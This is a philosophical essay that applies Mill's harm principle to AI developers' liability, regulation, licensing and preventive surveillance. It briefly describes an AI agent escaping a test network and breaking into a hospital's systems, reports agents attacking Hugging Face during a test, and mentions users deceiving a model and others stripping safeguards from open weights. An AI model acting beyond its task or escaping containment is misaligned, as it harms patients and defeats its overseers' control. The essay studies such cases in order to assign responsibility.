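Readers of Mill have long disagreed about whom society may restrain. In 1972 D. G. Brown defended the harm-causation reading, on which society may restrain only conduct that causes harm or is of a type that tends to. In 1979 David Lyons defended the harm-prevention reading, on which society may restrain any conduct if doing so prevents harm, whoever would have caused it. Mill's wording supports both. He writes that the purpose of coercion must be to prevent harm, but also, in the same paragraph, that the conduct itself must be likely to "produce evil to some one else". Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, point out that these are different principles and that Feinberg, like Mill, shifts between them.

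Lyons can point to Mill's view that society may force people to give evidence in court and to carry out easy rescues. A man who lets a stranger drown doesn't seem to have caused the drowning. Brown's supporters can answer that Mill thought people could cause evil by inaction as well as by action.

Mark Tunick's 2024 reading of Mill would help the developer most. He argues that society may restrain only the proximate cause of a harm, roughly the last person whose free choice led to it. He relies on Mill's testimony about the compulsory examination of prostitutes. Mill objected to singling out the women because their clients infected wives and other people who hadn't agreed to the risk. If that were Mill's general rule, the developer would be in the prostitute's position, and society could restrain only the hacker.

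Saunders replies in *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* that Mill was willing to have the women examined as long as the men were too, which Tunick's rule would forbid. Mill also seems willing to restrain indirect contributors elsewhere. In his footnote on tyrannicide, he allows the law to punish an instigator as well as the killer. He would also punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, even though the policeman commits none of the crimes he fails to stop. In an 1868 letter, he wanted tougher treatment of receivers of stolen goods, who steal nothing themselves, because "without them a criminal class, as a class, could not exist".

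This is good evidence against Tunick, but as Saunders acknowledges, it doesn't prove Lyons right. The instigator, the receiver and the policeman all contribute to a harm, so Mill might have held, as Samuel LaSelva suggests, that society may restrain anyone involved in the sequence of events leading to it. To choose between LaSelva and Lyons, we would need a case in which Mill permits coercing somebody who contributes nothing to the harm. Suppose a government wanted to make a video-game company lend its engineers to hospitals to repair their networks before the next attack. Society would have jurisdiction over the company on Lyons's reading, but not on LaSelva's unless failing to help counts as a contribution.

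This dispute doesn't help the developer, because its model is part of the sequence and both readings cover it. But the textbook the hacker learned to program from is part of the sequence too, and few people would hold its author responsible. So we need a way to tell which contributors should be held responsible for what other people choose.

### Remote harms and fair imputation

The criminal-law theorist Andreas von Hirsch calls a harm remote when it depends on some further contingency, such as another person's choice. Duff and Marshall's example is a man who leaves a gun and ammunition in his car. If somebody breaks in, takes the gun and shoots a stranger, the owner has made the shooting easier but has not committed it.

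In *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011), Simester and von Hirsch argue that a high enough chance of a shooting isn't sufficient reason to make a gun's owner a criminal. Ferzan explains their reasoning in a review of the book, *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point* (2013). They hold that people have a right to be treated as separate agents, each "distinctively responsible for the consequences of their own actions". Before the state punishes someone for making another person's crime more likely, it must show that it can fairly impute the crime to him, which requires that he have some "normative involvement" in it. Urging someone to commit the crime or advising him how to do it counts, but merely doing something that others might copy doesn't.

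Simester and von Hirsch judge a supplier by the product's core function. Unlike a car, a military flamethrower has no legitimate uses, so someone who hands one over is involved in what the recipient does with it. In borderline cases, they would require the supplier to have intended the criminal use.

A special duty can also make someone answerable for other people's choices. Mill's policeman has such a duty because of his job, and a private guard takes one on when he agrees to watch a warehouse. If the guard falls asleep and thieves empty the warehouse, he can't excuse himself by saying they stole of their own free will.

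Without such a limit, the state could punish people for crimes they had almost nothing to do with. Baker, in *The moral limits of criminalizing remote harms*, discusses the "broken windows" theory, according to which beggars signal to criminals that nobody polices a neighbourhood. A state that banned begging for this reason would punish beggars for robberies that other people might commit. Andrew Cornford adds in *Indirect Crimes* that such laws make our freedom to do valuable things depend on whether other people behave well. For example, if enough hackers misuse a model, honest programmers may lose access to it.

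Ferzan accepts that encouraging, advising or arming another person can implicate someone in what that person does, but she suspects that other acts can too. She quotes the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who says that nobody is entitled to send a jogger across Central Park at night to buy him cigarettes. Doing so wouldn't encourage a mugger, but it would expose the jogger to danger for a trivial reason. Ferzan would therefore ask whether a risk is justified, even when it comes from another person's choice. She admits that this moves the problem without solving it.

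Her question seems the better one for AI developers. Few of them will encourage an attack, and a general-purpose model is more like a car than a flamethrower, because causing harm is not its core function. If only encouragement and core function mattered, a developer could knowingly release a model that was very good at hacking, just to impress investors, and bear no responsibility for any attacks that resulted.

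### Acts that are "free, deliberate, and informed"

Two other legal philosophers, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, put the developer's defence in terms of causation. In their view, if one person creates a situation and another, who isn't working with him, exploits it by a "free, deliberate, and informed" act, that act normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility. Britain's highest court relied on this formula in the case of a drug user who injected himself and died. It held that the man who supplied the drug hadn't caused the death, because the user had chosen to inject himself.

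*Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) argues that the formula is a poor guide even to that case, since an addict who craves his next dose is an odd example of a free agent. The formula also doesn't fit other decisions. If a police officer accidentally kills a hostage whom a gunman is using as a shield, a court may hold the police liable for negligence and still treat the gunman as a cause of the death, so the last person to act can be responsible without relieving those who acted earlier.

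The article prefers Feinberg's rule that the more expectable someone's act is, the less likely it is to break the causal connection between an earlier person's act and the harm, even if the later act is voluntary. An act may be expectable because it is the sort of thing people do, or because the earlier person knew something special about whoever would do it.

Feinberg's rule is awkward for AI developers because they can predict the behavior of a large group of users better than that of any one user. Suppose a million people download a model, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of using it for a serious attack. The developer has no reason to suspect any particular person, but it should expect about ten attackers. If the users all decide independently, the chance of no attackers is only about one in 22,000. The developer can therefore confidently expect attacks, even though each attacker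 acts freely.

But being able to expect a harm can't be enough to make someone blameworthy for it. A car manufacturer can be practically certain that some of its customers will drive drunk, and we don't usually blame it for the deaths. Blame also depends on what good the product does and whether the manufacturer could reasonably have made the deaths less likely.

Blaming the developer doesn't excuse the hacker either. In *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, Bazargan-Forward argues that a criminal wrongs both the victims and anyone who wrongfully made the crime possible, because by committing it he makes that person accountable for it. The developer might therefore have its own complaint against the hacker, but it can't use this complaint as a defence, because only a developer that is accountable for the attack has it.

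### Mill on people who profit from vice

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that if people are free to do something that harms only themselves, others must generally be free to advise them to do it. He has doubts only about people who make a living by encouraging it, such as a pimp or the keeper of a gambling house. In their favour, he says that earning money from an otherwise permissible act can't make it criminal. Against them, he says that the state may want people to decide for themselves, without pressure from somebody who profits if they choose badly. He sees "considerable force" in the case against the gambling house, but won't say whether it justifies "the moral anomaly of punishing the accessary" when the gambler must go free.

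Mill hesitated over punishing the keeper of a gambling house because society has to let people gamble. That hesitation doesn't help a developer whose model a hacker has used against a hospital, since society doesn't have to allow such attacks. It is more relevant to a company that makes money by keeping lonely adults talking to a chatbot all night.

Mill is firmer about people who sell alcohol. He calls their interest in getting customers drunk "a real evil" that justifies restrictions and guarantees, though not a ban, because other customers need sellers for legitimate use. The state may also withdraw a publican's licence if his "connivance or incapacity" leads to repeated breaches of the peace, or if criminals use his house to plan their offences. A publican who connives at fights deserves blame for them, but one who is too feeble to stop them can also lose his licence, even though he may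 not be to blame.

### Three ways to shut down a hospital

The developer's defence depends on how its model came to do the damage. Suppose that in every case a hospital's computers are down for a week and several patients die.

A man with an ordinary account uses a model hosted on the developer's machines. He tells it that he is testing his own network, and it helps him break into a hospital's network. The developer has trained the model to refuse such requests and watches for abuse. The defence that a user's free choice relieves the developer of responsibility is strongest in this case, because the man's choice was free, deliberate and informed, he lied to get past the safeguards, and the developer neither encouraged him nor knew what he was doing.

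The defence fails if the developer did know. Suppose its monitoring system flags the conversation, an employee sees the hospital's name in it, and the company leaves the account open because the man is a good customer. Ferzan mentions a prisoner who gave another inmate a home-made knife, knowing that the inmate meant to stab a guard. It is hard to see why the prisoner or the company should escape responsibility just because they didn't want the harm to happen.

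In the open-weights case, the developer publishes a model with the same skills and safeguards. A stranger downloads it, removes the safeguards and posts the altered version, which the attacker then uses. Two people's choices now separate the developer from the hospital, but both were easy to predict, so the defence is weaker than it may look. The developer knew that people could remove the safeguards, and that among a very large number of users a few would probably want to. It also gave up the ability, which it would have had with a hosted model, to close the attacker's account or change the model after the first attack.

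The developer can still say that it gave nobody a reason to attack a hospital. This helps its defence somewhat on Feinberg's account, because he thinks an act belongs partly to whoever provoked it when the provocation was very strong, and here the motive was the attacker's own. The stranger may also be more to blame than the developer, particularly if he advertised his version as a tool for break-ins, which brings its core function much closer to a flamethrower's. But as the hostage case shows, one person's responsibility needn't cancel another's. The developer acted wrongly if the benefits of publishing didn't justify the risk it could foresee. The benefits might justify publishing a small model that adds little to what hackers can already do, but probably not one that is far better at hacking than anything else people can download.

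An AI system may cause harm that no human chose. For example, the developer might tell an AI agent to look for weaknesses in a test network, and the agent might find a way onto the internet and break into the hospital's computers, although nobody asked it to. The defence fails here because there is no criminal to blame. Hart and Honoré's formula covers the free acts of informed adults, and an AI system presumably isn't one. Duff and Marshall note that if a young child takes the gun from the car, we can't so readily shift responsibility onto the child. It seems even harder to shift it onto software that the developer trained and set running.

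The developer might blame the hospital for not installing an update. Simester holds that one person's failure to prevent a harm can't relieve another of responsibility for causing it. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, thinks Simester hasn't yet shown that his model is better than the more familiar one, in which a later event can always break the causal chain. Even on the familiar model, the hospital's carelessness looks like a weak excuse, since courts regularly hold an attacker responsible for a death to which negligent doctors contributed.

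The developer can still argue that it took every reasonable precaution, or that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, but neither argument relies on another person's free choice. Either might be a good excuse, though the second is harder to believe now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face.

### Blame and regulation

Even where the defence succeeds, it shows only that the developer isn't to blame for the attack, and a government can regulate people without blaming them. Duff and Marshall's example is the gun in the car. We might agree that gun owners should take care not to make shootings easier but disagree about what that requires, so a prudent legislature makes specific rules about who may own a gun and how to store it. These rules bind some owners who would never have put anyone in danger, but Duff and Marshall think such rules can still be legitimate if they prevent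 harm efficiently and don't impose an unreasonable burden.

A law could similarly require developers, before publishing a model's weights, to test how easily people can remove its safeguards. Even a developer with an unusually robust model would have to run the test, but this wouldn't imply that it had done anything wrong. The same is true of a duty to monitor a hosted model for abuse. The developer whom the man deceived may be as blameless as Mill's feeble publican, but the state can still require it to do more to prevent abuse.

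It is less clear what the state may do to a developer that breaks such a rule without endangering anyone. Duff and Marshall think the developer does wrong, because citizens ought to obey rules made for a legitimate purpose, and that this wrong gives the state a reason to punish the developer. Ferzan disagrees in at least some cases. She thinks a driver who goes through a red light at noon, with nobody in sight, does no wrong, and that the law should not make this an offence. The disagreement may not matter much for AI, because a developer that skips the test usually can't know that its model is safe.

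Cornford's concern about freedom applies to regulation as well as punishment. A ban on publishing a model would keep it from honest users because of what criminals might do with it. A duty to test the model first would only delay those users' access, unless the model failed the test.

### The reply that somebody else would release it anyway

A developer may also say that holding its model back would achieve nothing, because someone else will soon publish one just as good. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models are only four to six months behind the frontier.

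The availability of similar models elsewhere is a poor excuse for the developer's own conduct. A shopkeeper who sells a gun to a man he knows is planning a murder can't defend himself by saying the man could have bought one across the road. If that excused him, it would excuse the other shopkeeper too, and neither would be responsible for arming the murderer.

It is a better argument against regulation, because the second stage of the two-stage test concerns what a restraint would achieve. If the institute is right, stopping one frontier developer from publishing its weights might delay attackers by only four to six months. The value of the delay depends on what other people do in the meantime. If hospitals do nothing, the delay only postpones the attacks. But suppose that every two months, half of the hospitals still at risk repair their networks. A quarter would still be at risk after four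 months and an eighth after six, so an attacker with the same model would find far fewer victims.

The argument that others will publish a similar model anyway is strongest when people can already download one that is just as capable, since stopping the developer would then deprive attackers of very little. It is weaker when a rule could also bind the developer's rivals. If five companies each make this argument about the other four, a rule covering all five would remove its basis, although a sixth company in another country might still publish.

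The reply that a rival will have an equally capable agent in six months fails when no human chooses the attack. If one company's agent escapes and breaks into a hospital's systems, the rival's future agent makes no difference to the patients. The rival's agent may never escape, and if it does, that will be a second accident.

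## Whether preventive powers would do more harm than they prevent

A rule that binds every developer needs officials with the power to enforce it, and Mill thought such power was dangerous. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, he accepts that a government may take precautions against crime as well as punish it. But he warns that prevention is "far more liable to be abused, to the prejudice of liberty" than punishment, because one could argue, "and fairly too", that almost any legitimate freedom makes some crime easier.

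Mill's phrase "and fairly too" implies that officials can abuse this power without lying, since cash does help thieves and private conversation does help conspirators. A government has to wait for a crime and find the person who committed it before it can punish, but it can take preventive measures against anybody. A chatbot can help a little with almost any crime, so an official could truthfully give a reason for monitoring almost any conversation with one.

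Mill ends the book with a broader argument about government and "the great evil of adding unnecessarily to its power". He says this argument isn't strictly about liberty, because it concerns what the state does for people rather than what it stops them from doing. He argues that if the state ran the railways, the banks and the universities, and everyone who worked there depended on it for promotion, the country would be free only in name, even with a free press and an elected parliament. A more efficient state would make this worse, because it would attract the ablest people and leave nobody outside it competent to criticize it. A government that took over frontier AI development would come much closer to what Mill feared than one that inspected private companies, though even the inspectors would have to come from the small number of people who understand the technology.

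Mill also thought it "too dangerous a power" for governments to exclude anyone from a profession, even teaching, for lacking qualifications. Governments could issue certificates, but these should carry only the weight public opinion gave them. He did accept a licence for selling drink, because crimes so often begin in pubs. So he seems to allow licensing as a precaution against a particular danger to others, but not as a general test of who is fit to do a job.

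### Howard's case against licensing AI

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, applies a similar worry to AI in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a proposal to set safety standards for frontier models and perhaps license them.

He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool won't cause harm, any more than a manufacturer can guarantee this of a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore deny the public the model itself and let them use only a restricted service. The company's staff would still have the full model. If AI became extremely powerful, they would have an enormous advantage over everybody else, and people who wanted power would try to steal the weights or get jobs at the companies and government departments that controlled them. The board that decided who could build such models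 would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

He also worries about enforcement. Gamers' computers contain the same kind of chip that developers use to train models, and people can link their machines over the internet to train one together. He concludes that a government could enforce limits on training only by watching what people do on their own computers.

Howard argues that licensing is unnecessary if AI turns out to be only moderately powerful, and that it gives overwhelming power to a few people if AI is overwhelmingly powerful. Assuming that AI will be very powerful therefore doesn't refute his argument, because people who expect superintelligence have more reason than anyone to worry about who will control it.

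Howard would regulate uses instead. For example, the law could make people disclose that they are connecting an AI system to sensitive infrastructure, and could require safety checks first. He argues that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. This argument looked more plausible in 2023 than it does now. Developers have to run a model to train and test it, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when no customer was using them.

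His point about home computers also depends on what people can train on them. The leading models still come from a few companies with huge data centres, which a government can inspect without searching anyone's home. But training is getting cheaper, so he may eventually be right about models as capable as today's.

### From SB 1047 to the proposed slowdown

The first big political test came in California, where the legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut down the models under their control, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

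Howard opposed laws that restrict the release of models. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), he distinguishes releasing a model (publishing it) from deploying it in a product or service. Big technology companies mostly deploy their models, so a law restricting release would not affect them and might even help them. After the veto, the newsletter From the New World, in *Progressive “Groups”, AI, and Diminishing Returns*, attacked AI safety campaigners for "authoritarian laws" and a "failed attempt to ban open source AI". SB 1047 did not ban open source AI, though a developer might have stopped publishing weights for fear of being held responsible for what other people did with them.

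The theory that safety laws protect big companies doesn't fit SB 1047 well. According to an essay in New Humanist, four in five Americans supported the bill, and lobbying by industry groups and companies such as OpenAI helped to defeat it. A company can dislike the cost of a law and still gain if the law hurts its rivals more, but OpenAI evidently didn't expect to benefit from this one.

The theory fits the events of September 2026 better, because this time the leading companies were asking for a slowdown. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) quotes Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, as saying that a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the few labs with the most computing power and money. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, said that smaller companies would have to sell themselves to the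 leaders or close. Four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down.

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He argued that if their unreleased models were so frightening, they could slow down by themselves. He suspected "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets the state to write rules in its favour.

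Sacks is right that each company can stop without a law, but stopping voluntarily might not achieve much. David Bellamy, a scientist at an institute that develops open-source AI, told NPR that the institute's model was about six months behind the leaders. If he is right, a pause by the two leading companies would hold back the most capable models for about six months before somebody else caught up.

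The objection about entrenchment also depends on the type of restraint. If every company has to stop training, the leader stays ahead, as Bellamy fears. But if the law sets a ceiling at the leader's current capability, everyone below it can keep working and the gap closes. Critics of a freeze therefore have less reason to object to a ceiling, unless small companies can't afford to comply with it.

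Howard has suggested something similar for people who want to slow down AI that improves itself. In a June 2026 thread quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), he says the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else gets access. He thinks the frontier by definition wouldn't advance, but a rival could use the model to build a better one and would have to stop only after it had taken the lead. The scheme also gives potential attackers the access that other safety rules try to deny them. Howard himself would rather open up the technology than slow it down.

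### Power in private hands

Defenders of restraint can reply that AI is already concentrating power without any licensing board. In Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, says that three companies control two-thirds of America's cloud computing capacity. Sacks, who opposes the companies' proposals, says that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier.

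Mill distrusted the state, but he also wrote that it must "maintain a vigilant control" over any power it allows one person to have over others. His main example was the family. Husbands had almost despotic power over their wives, and people wrongly treated a father's control over his children as part of his own liberty. A company that controls a technology everybody depends on has power of this sort, although its customers can leave more easily than a wife could in Mill's time.

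This reply shows that doing nothing is also risky, but not that a licence would help. A licence could leave the same companies in charge and add officials who depend on them for expertise. Open models are a check on the companies' power, and a rule against publishing dangerous weights would weaken it. Supervised access for outside researchers and smaller firms would make up for only part of that loss.

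### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Some people think the greater danger is a government too weak to prevent a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

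Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, civilization couldn't survive. The threat of punishment wouldn't be enough, because some of these people wouldn't care about it. Bostrom argues that only "extremely effective preventive policing" could make such a world safe. In one version of this policing, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers can send a drone to investigate.

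A government couldn't build this system in the few days between a discovery and its first use, so Bostrom considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He acknowledges that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could turn it on. Precautions could include requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use the system, and showing each official only what they need to see. Bostrom doesn't conclude that we should build it, and says almost nothing about the arguments against. Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world as vulnerable as Bostrom suggests, and warns against relying too much on governance.

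Bostrom's argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns, such as releasing a plague. Training an AI model isn't one of these. But he also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more oppressive one begun in a crisis. This could justify modest restraint of AI companies now. Inspecting five companies before they publish a dangerous model is much easier than watching millions of people who have downloaded it.

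### Huemer's case for an intrusive state

Michael Huemer, the philosopher who posed the paradox about risk thresholds, reached a similar problem from a libertarian starting point. In *The Case for Tyranny*, a blog post from 2020, he says that he has found an argument against liberty that is hard to answer. (He admits that he chose the title to attract readers, and that he means a "pretty intrusive state".)

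Technology tends to become more powerful and cheaper to use, and people can nearly always do harm with it. If this continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply, and among eight billion people, somebody will want to.

Huemer considers three remedies. Governments could tightly control the few most dangerous technologies. This has worked so far with nuclear weapons, but there may eventually be too many dangerous technologies to control or even anticipate. Governments could also build defences, but destroying things is usually easier than protecting them. The third remedy is to monitor everyone all the time, especially government officials. Huemer asks readers to suggest a better idea.

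One reader objected that the state is itself a threat to human survival. Huemer replied that individuals would be a far greater threat if they had the same weapons. A rough calculation supports him. If each of eight billion people had a one in a billion chance per year of using a world-destroying device, humanity's chance of surviving the year would be about one in 3,000. If only nine governments had the device, and each had a one in 1,000 chance per year of using it, a million times each person's chance, humanity's chance of surviving the year would be about 99.1%.

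But Huemer's reply compares only the risks of extinction, so it doesn't address Howard's fear of oppression. Huemer trusts large groups with such a device because nearly everyone wants to survive. That is a good reason to think a government won't deliberately destroy the world, but not that it won't oppress people, since officials can survive in a tyranny.

### The record of encryption controls

American export controls on encryption show what a preventive power can do. The government treated strong encryption as a weapon because foreign enemies and criminals could use it to hide their messages. In the 1990s software companies could easily export only weak encryption, typically with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student broke a message protected by such a key in about eight days.

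The export controls on encryption support Mill's warning. The government was reasonably concerned that criminals would use encryption, but it used that concern to justify stopping Bernstein, a doctoral student, from publishing a paper. Strong encryption spread abroad anyway, partly through PGP, a free program released in 1991. The controls also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported the weak encryption once required for export, and that attackers could force them to use it.

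But the encryption controls didn't lead to tyranny, and the government lifted most of them in 2000 after lawsuits and pressure from industry. This counts against the fear that such powers can never be undone, though perhaps only slightly. Rich American companies opposed the controls because they were losing sales. If AI rules protected the richest companies from competition, those companies would have less reason to campaign for repeal.

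Controls on nuclear weapons have a better record. Bostrom partly credits treaties and other efforts against proliferation for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons and no private group is believed ever to have had one. Making a bomb takes kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, so governments can control the material without searching every home. Frontier training is similar because it needs large numbers of specialised chips. Published weights are more like PGP, since anyone can copy them. A government should therefore be able to control large training runs with fairly limited powers, but it would need very intrusive powers to control weights after publication.

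### Safeguards and their limits

New Humanist recommends that laws against AI catastrophe be limited in scope, reversible and open to challenge. It says that in a panic, experts may argue that "extinction has no appeals process" and call these safeguards luxuries.

A narrow law protects most people from the reasoning Mill warned about, in which almost any freedom can be restricted because it makes some crime easier. If the law covers only a handful of companies and a short list of dangerous capabilities, officials can't use it to justify reading a student's essay. But a narrow law may also miss dangerous models. Newsom objected to SB 1047 partly because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. If the legislature extends the law to smaller models, it weakens the protection that the narrow scope provided.

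An expiry date makes the government justify its power again. The EU AI Act requires periodic reviews but, as New Humanist points out, has no firm expiry clause. Even a firm date may not achieve much. Congress set parts of the Patriot Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, to expire in 2005, but kept renewing some of them until 2020. An expiry date can also end a power while the danger is still growing.

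Judicial review lets a developer challenge an order before a judge who is independent of the regulator. If waiting would be dangerous, officials could be allowed to stop a training run for a few days, after which they would have to persuade a judge to extend the order. However, few judges can assess evidence about an AI model, and a judge who is told that millions may die will probably defer to the regulator's experts.

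Published reasons help outsiders notice when those experts are wrong, but sometimes the reasons are dangerous to publish. Bostrom imagines the physicist Leo Szilard discovering an easy way to make a nuclear bomb and trying to persuade his colleagues not to publish related work. Telling them why would spread the secret, but few would listen without a reason. A regulator could show its evidence only to trusted outsiders, but then the public would have to trust those outsiders. In the late 1970s the magazine The Progressive decided to publish secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, objected to letting "a few designated 'experts'" declare topics off-limits.

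Mill's safeguard is to give a central authority a lot of information but little power. For local government, he wanted a central body with "a right to know all that is done", which would share what it learned. The legislature would make the rules, and if local officials broke them, the central body would have to appeal to the courts or the voters. An AI regulator designed this way could inspect every frontier training run, but could stop one only by showing a court that the developer had broken a law.

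Mill made an exception for the Poor Law Board, which supervised relief for the poor, and accepted its stronger powers because mismanagement in one district harmed the whole country. An AI catastrophe would spread much further, so he might have accepted stronger powers for an AI regulator too. The regulator would probably need them, since new models appear faster than legislatures can write rules for them.

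## Whether Mill's utilitarianism lets catastrophic stakes override the principle

A regulator doesn't need an exception to the harm principle to stop a dangerous training run, however much power that takes. The developer is endangering other people, so society has jurisdiction, and extinction counts as a very large harm at the second stage, when society weighs whether to interfere. The principle even allows some burdens on people who endanger nobody. In *On Liberty*, Mill lets society compel a person to bear "his fair share in the common defence" and in other joint work that the society protecting him needs. A government could therefore tax everyone to pay for vaccine factories, or make hospitals repair their networks.

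The question of an override arises when a government wants to go further than the harm principle allows, for example by monitoring everyone's computers, stopping people from arguing that AI is safe, or restraining a mathematician whose paper might conceivably lead to disaster.

The mathematician's case is the easiest. If somebody can specify how his paper would cause a disaster and give some evidence for it, the risk is definite and the government can act within the principle. Otherwise, the government would be setting the principle aside because of a danger it has no evidence for.

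Surveillance is a harder case because the danger may be real even though nearly everyone being watched is harmless. Suppose a government knows that a hobbyist somewhere is training a very dangerous model at home, but doesn't know who. It might want to inspect every home computer in the country. On Lyons's reading of Mill, society may restrain any conduct if doing so prevents harm, so even these inspections wouldn't require overriding the principle. But then only the second stage protects the harmless majority, and it raises the same problem of whether Mill's reasons for liberty can hold up when eight billion lives are weighed against them.

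### "Absolutely" and "ultimate appeal"

Mill writes that his principle is "entitled to govern absolutely" society's use of compulsion. Two paragraphs later he declines to rely on "abstract right, as a thing independent of utility", and calls utility "the ultimate appeal on all ethical questions". In the simplest version of utilitarianism, the right act is the available one that produces the most happiness. If inspecting every computer would save humanity, doing so seems right by that standard, even though an absolute principle protecting harmless people seems to forbid it.

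Mill adds that he means utility "in the largest sense", based on a person's lasting interests as "a progressive being", someone who can develop and improve. His readers disagree about how far this qualification removes the conflict.

### Liberty as a rule that utility recommends

People who tried to work out the happiest outcome in every case would often get it wrong, so a utilitarian may do better to choose good rules and follow them. Henry West reads Mill this way in *Mill's On Liberty* (2009), a collection edited by C. L. Ten. On West's reading, we appeal to utility when we choose the rule, but not each time liberty conflicts with something else we value. This still leaves some room for exceptions, and West quotes Mill's remark in *Utilitarianism* that every ethical creed allows "a certain latitude, under the moral responsibility of the agent", for peculiar circumstances.

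Ten (1980), in *Mill on Liberty*, discusses a stricter version by Rolf Sartorius. If most acts of a certain kind do harm, a few do good, and people who try to pick out the good ones usually fail, a utilitarian has reason to prohibit them all. Sartorius thinks Mill saw interference with self-regarding conduct this way, though Sartorius himself believes we can reliably identify a few good exceptions, such as laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets.

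Extreme stakes weaken this argument. Suppose that over a century a government hears 21 claims that only breaking the harm principle can prevent a disaster, and that one of them is true. If officials can't tell which, they should refuse all 21 as long as the true disaster is less than 20 times as bad as a mistaken override. That condition may well hold if the disaster is a riot, but it fails if the disaster is extinction and each mistake takes away a few months of liberty. By the same reasoning, officials should then grant all 21.

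But a mistaken override may last longer than a few months. If each of the 20 mistakes has a 5% chance of turning into a permanent tyranny, the government should expect about one permanent tyranny for the one extinction it prevents. If firm expiry dates reduce that chance to 0.5%, the expected number of tyrannies falls to 0.1. All these figures are invented. So a utilitarian who takes extinction seriously can't defend an exceptionless rule just by pointing out that officials make mistakes. He has to show that the mistakes would be terrible too, which depends largely on how easily people can undo them.

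R. M. Hare's utilitarianism gives the rule more support in a crisis. Ten explains that Hare distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. With time and full information, we can apply the utilitarian principle directly and use it to choose our everyday principles. In ordinary life we lack time, information or self-discipline, so we should follow those everyday principles. Officials who believe that a catastrophe is days away are short of all three. On Hare's theory, they should therefore distrust their own calculations when an override looks most attractive. The theory still allows an exception, because a utilitarian who somehow knew all the facts would have to break the rule, however reluctantly.

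Ten sees a "fatal flaw" in this reading of Mill. He argues that Mill feared beliefs would harden into prejudices, so Mill couldn't have wanted people to hold the harm principle too rigidly to reconsider it. This objection seems overstated. A surgical team can debate its checklist at monthly meetings and still refuse to debate it during an operation. Similarly, citizens can debate in calm times what an emergency law should allow, and officials can then keep to it in an emergency.

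### Liberty as a condition of progress

Another reconciliation starts from what Mill means by utility. For Mill, the free development of individuality is one of the main ingredients of well-being, so a government that takes most decisions away from people removes part of their well-being even if it makes them safer and more comfortable. In his introduction to the 2009 collection, Ten makes a similar point about thought, arguing that intellectual progress includes the freedom to challenge beliefs as well as the replacement of false beliefs by true ones. Riley (1998), in a guide also called *Mill on Liberty*, says that Mill's case for absolute liberty in self-regarding matters rests partly on the value of self-development.

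On this reading, a government can't justify taking away liberty by adding up small comforts for many people. But extinction would end all progress, so someone who values people as progressive beings has at least as strong a reason to prevent it as someone who values only their comfort.

The progress-based reading mainly affects which means of prevention are acceptable. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill imagines a good despot who manages everything well. Such a ruler would have to be "all-seeing" as well as good, informed of everything his officials do in every district. Mill's objection would stand even if AI could provide this knowledge, because he grants that the despot has it and still objects to one man with superhuman mental activity running the lives of "a mentally passive people". He thinks such people would lose interest in public affairs and stop developing the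 abilities they never have a chance to use.

Mill also considers a despot who keeps his power in reserve and lets the people carry on almost as if they governed themselves. This resembles Bostrom's surveillance system, built in advance and left mostly switched off. Mill admits the despot's restraint would remove many of the evils of despotism. But the citizens would know they held their liberty "on sufferance", because the ruler could take it back at any moment.

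On this view, a temporary loss of liberty is much less serious than extinction because people can recover from it. Even a long tyranny leaves people alive who might end it. The progress-based reading can therefore support overriding the principle to prevent extinction, but it gives a strong reason to choose restrictions that people can reverse.

### Ten's doubts about Mill's utilitarianism

Ten thinks these reconciliations fail because Mill isn't consistently a utilitarian. A utilitarian has to count every pleasure and pain, including a religious bigot's distress at what his neighbours do in private, but Mill gives that distress no weight. Ten contrasts Mill with his contemporary and critic James Fitzjames Stephen, who valued even the "pleasures of malevolence", the pleasure people get from seeing someone they hate suffer. If enough people in a country would enjoy seeing homosexuals punished,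 a utilitarian like Stephen would have to count their enjoyment in favour of punishment.

Defenders of Mill have replied that self-regarding conduct isn't a moral matter at all, and so shouldn't be punished. The Victorian Web's *Moral and Non-Moral Appraisals of Conduct*, a chapter from Ten's book, argues that if the final aim is to maximize happiness, society should punish people whenever that increases happiness, however we classify their conduct. Self-regarding conduct therefore has "no secure refuge from intervention".

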